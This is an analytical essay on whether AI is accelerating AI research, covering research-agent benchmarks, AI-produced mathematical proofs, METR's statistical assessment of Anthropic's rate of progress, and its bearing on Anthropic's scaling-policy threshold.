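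Sankaralingam goes further and argues that once someone has stated a problem precisely enough, the solution follows. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, he concludes that ideas are now plentiful and that the hard part is evaluating them and choosing the right problems. The Gauntlet supports the claim that ideas are plentiful only if its problem descriptions did not reveal too much of the solutions. It offers little evidence that AI can choose good problems, because human researchers had already chosen the problems it used.

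The opposing view is that some advances change the set of options, so no search among the old options can reach them. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArchEval v0.5* that searching a narrow set of designs would not naturally produce ideas such as quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits), sparsity (skipping calculations involving zeros) or disaggregated serving (using separate machines to read a prompt and to write the answer).

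ArchEval tests how much agents depend on the framework people build for them. It has 20 hardware-design challenges at three levels of support. At the first level, agents get a ready-made system for simulating designs and comparing results. At the second, they get the simulator's code and must set up their own experiments. At the third, they must submit a design without running any simulation.

With full support, all four agents tested matched or beat the human-provided baselines overall. Without simulations, only GPT-5.5 stayed ahead of the baselines. Its designs performed 1.21 times as well on average and won on 13 of the 20 challenges, but its predictions of how they would perform passed the benchmark's check on only three challenges. Even GPT-5.5's lead is uncertain, because each agent had only one run and, if each challenge were a coin flip, an agent would win at least 13 of 20 about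 13% of the time.

These results show that agents get much of their strength from fast feedback. They are weaker evidence about invention, because human engineers also need simulations, and an agent that fails to predict a design's speed could still think of a new kind of design.

Human researchers can be slow to see such changes. Answering a prompt involves a reading phase, limited by computing power, and a writing phase, limited by memory speed. Sankaralingam points out that chip companies kept building one type of chip for both phases, although simple calculations could have revealed the opportunity years before a 2024 paper described it. He sees this as an argument for automated search, though the argument would be stronger if an AI system had spotted such an opportunity without a paper to start from.

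Recombination can probably produce a new principle sometimes. Quantization, for example, applies the old idea of rounding to neural networks, and it is important because of what it made possible. But a system that only combines techniques within a problem someone else has defined will have few chances to make that kind of discovery, and most of the agents in these studies worked that way.

### Proofs that nobody had before

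Mathematics provides much clearer evidence of new results. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In October 2026, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean has checked the main result of this proof too.

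The usual doubts about novelty do not apply to these results, because specialists had searched for answers for decades and there was no finished solution for a model to copy or disguise. Nobody can argue that the proof of an open conjecture was already known, as they can with AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices.

The proofs also weaken the contrast between recombination and discovery, because a formal proof can establish something nobody knew even though every step follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. It will take longer to learn whether the proofs contain methods that mathematicians will use elsewhere. People had posed both problems, so the proofs are not evidence that the models can choose important questions.

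Research agents that design AI systems have no equivalent of Lean, which checks proofs, to certify that a new architecture will still be better in a model a thousand times larger. An agent with the same inventive ability would have to establish its gains through expensive and noisy training runs, where a good new idea could easily lose to a familiar one with a lucky score. The proofs do show that the review's count of three novel solutions is a poor guide to the inventiveness of newer models, since the models it covered were already months old when the proofs appeared.

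## How fast Anthropic's models improve, and how much of it is due to AI

Benchmarks for research agents score one design or one agent at a time. A company's rate of progress also depends on its staff, its chips and the training methods it has found. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team used Anthropic's internal data to study whether the company as a whole was progressing faster. METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

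Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. The team also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

### What the team could see

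METR's evaluation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Park's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026) lists the data that Anthropic supplied, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, and forecasts for a future model. METR had to request each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered too sensitive.

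*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the team neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. The team did learn when each one became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can help with research inside the company long before the public hears of it, and the public may never hear of some models.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of AI models from the companies it works with, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

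### Three growth rates

Acceleration is the ratio of the new growth rate to the old one. An index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30 has an acceleration of 2. For a quantity that multiplies each year, the ratio compares the logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Something that used to triple every year and now grows ninefold has accelerated by a factor of ln 9 / ln 3 = 2, because it now makes two years of its old progress in one.

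The choice of reference rate matters as much as the formula. Park describes three rates in METR's report: the historical rate, the current rate, and the counterfactual rate, which is how fast Anthropic would be progressing now if it could not use AI. In METR's invented example, a quantity used to double every year, now grows ninefold a year, and would triple every year without AI. Progress is ln 9 / ln 2 = 3.2 times as fast as in the past, but only ln 9 / ln 3 = 2 times as fast as it would be without AI. The historical and current rates can be measured, but the counterfactual rate has to be estimated.

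### How the capabilities index works

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method comes from item response theory, which places models and tests on the same scale. In its basic form, a model with ability *θ* has an expected score on a benchmark of

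1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

where *β* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Models need not all take the same tests, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if the old model's benchmarks have become too easy.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an *α* of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, one with 165 scores 82%, and one with 180 scores 95%. Near 50%, one more percentage point raises the estimated ability by 0.4 points. At 95%, it raises the estimate by 2.5 points, so a few faulty questions can noticeably change a strong model's rating. This is a concern for AECI because, as METR acknowledges, Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on many of its benchmarks.

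### Measuring a change in slope

A simple model of acceleration fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date *t*₀:

score = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀)

The score rises by *b* points per year before that date and by *b* + *c* points per year afterwards, so the acceleration is (*b* + *c*)/*b*. In METR's main analysis, AECI rose by 15 points per year before October 2025 and by 29 points per year afterwards. The acceleration is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

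The interval is wide partly because a year is a short time over which to measure a slope. For example, if eight models appear at equal intervals over a year and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 2.2 points a year. If the measured slope is 29, the true slope could easily be 25 or 33. If the old slope were exactly 15, the acceleration would then be 1.7 or 2.2, and uncertainty about the old slope widens the range further.

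According to Brinsa, METR's interval includes only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. That choice can also change the result. When Epoch AI tests for acceleration, it prepares the data in several ways, such as keeping only models that set a record or only the main numbered releases. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that at Anthropic, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

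The internal models also help distinguish a lasting speedup from a single leap. The index would also have risen 29 points in a year if progress had continued at 15 points a year and one exceptional model had added another 14. Only later models can show whether the faster pace continued. If there was a single leap, it probably came with Mythos, a family of models more capable than Anthropic's earlier Opus line. Mowshowitz thinks that a single leap could explain the results from the public models alone, but that the internal models rule it out.

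Progress could have both jumped once and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope still increased by a factor of 1.63, or 1.69 if the change began ten weeks later. These are informal fits to a published graph, but they suggest that a real acceleration could be well below a factor of 1.9.

### Why the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9

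METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices. Brinsa attributes this to different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because an ability score has no natural unit. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 115 and 144. The second gain is 1.9 times the first. On another scale, the same models might score 100, 115 and 133, which keeps them in the same order but reduces the ratio to 1.2. Benchmark results clearly show that the third model is the best, but the size of its lead, 18 points or 29, depends partly on the assumptions behind the scale. More data about these models would not necessarily settle how large the lead is.

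Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. If its normal rate had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the acceleration would be 1.6.

METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

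A trend for the whole industry is not necessarily more reliable than a trend for one company. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. Combined growth accelerated because Anthropic's share of the total grew, which would have happened even if each company's growth rate had stayed constant.

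### Dividing up the credit

METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies to October 2026. If the historical rate is 1, the current rate is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. AI would account for about 0.7 of that increase (0.8 × 0.9) and other causes for about 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its historical rate.

| Share of the extra 0.9 due to AI | Rate without AI (historical rate = 1) | Current rate divided by rate without AI |
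|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 80% | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 20% | 1.72 | 1.10 |

So even if both of METR's central estimates are right, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not 1.9 times.

AI's contribution to the whole year's progress was probably smaller than 80%. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's influence grew later. If AI added nothing in October 2025 and its contribution rose steadily to 11.2 points a year (80% of the extra 14), it would have added 5.6 points over the year, or 40% of the extra progress.

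If AI's contribution grew while the index rose in a straight line, the other causes must have weakened at about the same rate. A new training method may have given its largest gains early, just as AI assistance was improving. Or the line may not really have been straight. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the index covers so few models and its scores are so noisy.

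### The rival causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it would have had to grow faster to explain the acceleration.

Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and by dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned it. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, though many of the extra ideas may be poor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

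A new training method could also explain much of the change. Epoch AI found that the record score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. In a 2026 comment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the earlier acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's own slope roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were too weak in 2024. Anthropic's acceleration could have come from the same change in training, made later.

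This is a serious alternative, and the index alone cannot rule it out, because a better training method and better research agents would both make the line steeper. One difficulty is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, months before the slope changed, though it may have expanded that kind of training only later. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is compatible with this explanation. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then.

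### What would show that AI is responsible

The most direct way to measure AI's contribution would be to randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without AI, then compare how much each team improved a model with the same computing budget. The experiment would need to run for months, since writing code faster does not guarantee a better model.

Such experiments are becoming difficult even for ordinary programming. METR (2026) reported in February that its study of developers' productivity had become unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Developers who benefit most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

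Anthropic could instead compare research teams that received a new model at different times. Monthly figures on hiring, computing power for experiments and the efficiency of its training methods would also help. If hiring and computing power grew steadily but efficiency began rising faster soon after each new model became available, AI would be a likely cause, though less so if the speedup began before the model was available. Training a successor takes time, so the comparison would have to allow for a delay between better research and better models.

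### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material that METR could not describe. Readers would need this kind of evidence to check the 80% estimate. One researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration appears in the report as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so readers know of a rival explanation but cannot judge how strong it is.

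The redacted evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR disclosed where redacted material had influenced its conclusions, which makes them easier to assess. Still, the public can check only part of the argument, and METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

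Anthropic said that the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about competitors is reasonable, since an explanation of why Anthropic had sped up could help other companies do the same. But the concern is strongest for the evidence that would be most useful to readers.

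Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safer. Outsiders therefore have no independent evidence about whether safety research was getting its share of computing power as progress sped up, though the check would not have changed the estimate of acceleration.

### Code, surveys and the 26% estimate

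In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may overrate another model's contribution. Outsiders cannot reproduce this estimate or OpenAI's self-improvement index.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the work Claude leads had previously taken 26% of the company's research time and now took none, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller because the work Claude leads still takes time. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating all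 of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate, although companies usually hand over the easiest work first.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In an October securities filing, the company gave a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter and said that Claude had written over 90% of the code contributed in September. If both figures measure roughly the same thing, code output rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Nothing in the capabilities index suggests that research sped up nearly that much, so the amount of code, though easy to count, is a poor guide to progress.

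The eightfold increase may still be somewhat informative. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, it implied that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate is for individuals, whose extra work may not improve the company's models in proportion.

Surveys ask staff directly how much AI helps them. In May 2026 METR criticised a survey used in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, overly coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, mainly because of other evidence, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low at the time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report also relied on internal evaluations and monitoring that Anthropic had not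 made public.

METR also ran a survey of AI use, and described surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence (METR, 2026). They are cheap to run, but people find it hard to answer complicated numerical questions accurately. In October, Anthropic staff voted with emoji in informal polls on how much the company's best internal model sped them up. On average, they said it made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

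### How twelve times could become two

Individual researchers could gain a lot even if the company gains much less. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers a model of how this might work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

In the model, capability grows through better algorithms, at a rate *g*, and through more training compute, at a rate *k*. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve at a rate of 2(*g* + *k*) − *k* to double the overall rate of progress. That is 2 + *k*/*g* times their old rate, or 2.5 to 3 times if *k* is between half of *g* and equal to it. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

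Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments, then making algorithms improve *m* times as fast with the same computing power takes *m*² times as much labour. For *m* between 2 and 3, that is 4 to 9 times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that researchers may now need to be about 10 times as productive to maintain the pace.

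This is close to the staff's answer of 12, but the agreement is weak evidence because the model's result depends heavily on the square roots. If algorithms need to improve 2.5 times as fast and labour has an exponent of 0.5, labour must increase 6.3-fold. With an exponent of 0.7 it must increase only 3.7-fold, and with 0.3 it must increase 21-fold. Choosing an exponent between 0.3 and 0.7 could therefore make the model fit any poll result between about 4 and 21.

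Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that companies should explain how they connect staff surveys about productivity to overall progress. For example, if Anthropic expected progress to double only when staff reported a 40-fold gain, it should say so, because the reported figure would then be a loose impression rather than a measure of productivity.

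### Counting discoveries

Public discoveries offer a way to look for acceleration without relying on a company's data. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Cunningham and Rush of METR looked for changes in slope in the number or quality of new results, using January 2026 as a possible turning point. They counted any advance in public knowledge, whether or not AI had contributed.

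Human Progress quotes findings that discoveries of security flaws in software had increased sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but that optimizations, such as faster algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically. Optimizations are the closest of the three to AI research, so this is some evidence against a large acceleration in public work. However, companies may keep their best algorithms secret. AI agents also collected and analysed the data, so mistakes probably remain, and the analysis came before the OpenAI proofs of October and December.

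The number of discoveries can also rise because more people are looking. The sharp increase in discovered security flaws shows that AI tools help find them, but it doesn't show that each discovery takes less effort or that the models are improving faster.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The exact size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks from its models, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating that research, not to more computing power or other inputs. Park notes that the policy distinguishes this doubling in the rate of progress from a doubling of researchers'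 productivity.

Anthropic stated in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) described this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's central estimates for October are 1.6 on that comparison, and 1.9 or about 2 compared with the historical rate. So a company could truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed while being very close to the policy's first condition.

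The private version of the report was less reassuring. Brinsa writes that it gave a central estimate just below two and described an overall acceleration above two as plausible, though Anthropic thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

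In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said in documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

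No available measurement could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, since even METR's narrowest uncertainty range runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The result also depends on which earlier period counts as the "fastest sustained rate". A sharp threshold is useful for making a company act, but with evidence this uncertain, Anthropic would have to decide in advance whether to act when it is plausible, likely or nearly certain that the threshold has been crossed. If it waited for near certainty, it could end up acting well after the crossing.

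### Whether the acceleration will continue

The doubled rate of progress could hold, fall, or rise further as each model helps build a better one. Cotra considers METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion and stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. He was surprised mainly by how many people had not expected the result. For example, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that progress would accelerate by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

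The index alone does not show compounding. Its new trend, a straight line rising 29 points a year, is steeper than the old one, but compounding would make it curve upwards. METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted, so readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR ruled them out. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) accepts that AI is helping researchers build better AI faster, but cautions that the findings may not extend to complex work that lacks clear answers.

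The strongest argument for compounding is indirect. If ideas are getting harder to find and computing power is not growing faster than before, researchers must keep becoming more productive to sustain even a steady gain of 29 points a year. Steady gains over a long period would therefore suggest that AI's help was still growing. This argument depends on AI being the main cause, which is the part of METR's assessment that outsiders are least able to check.

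People still direct the process. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. The faster progress measured so far comes mainly from people working with AI, and it could continue for some time even if no agent can build its own successor.
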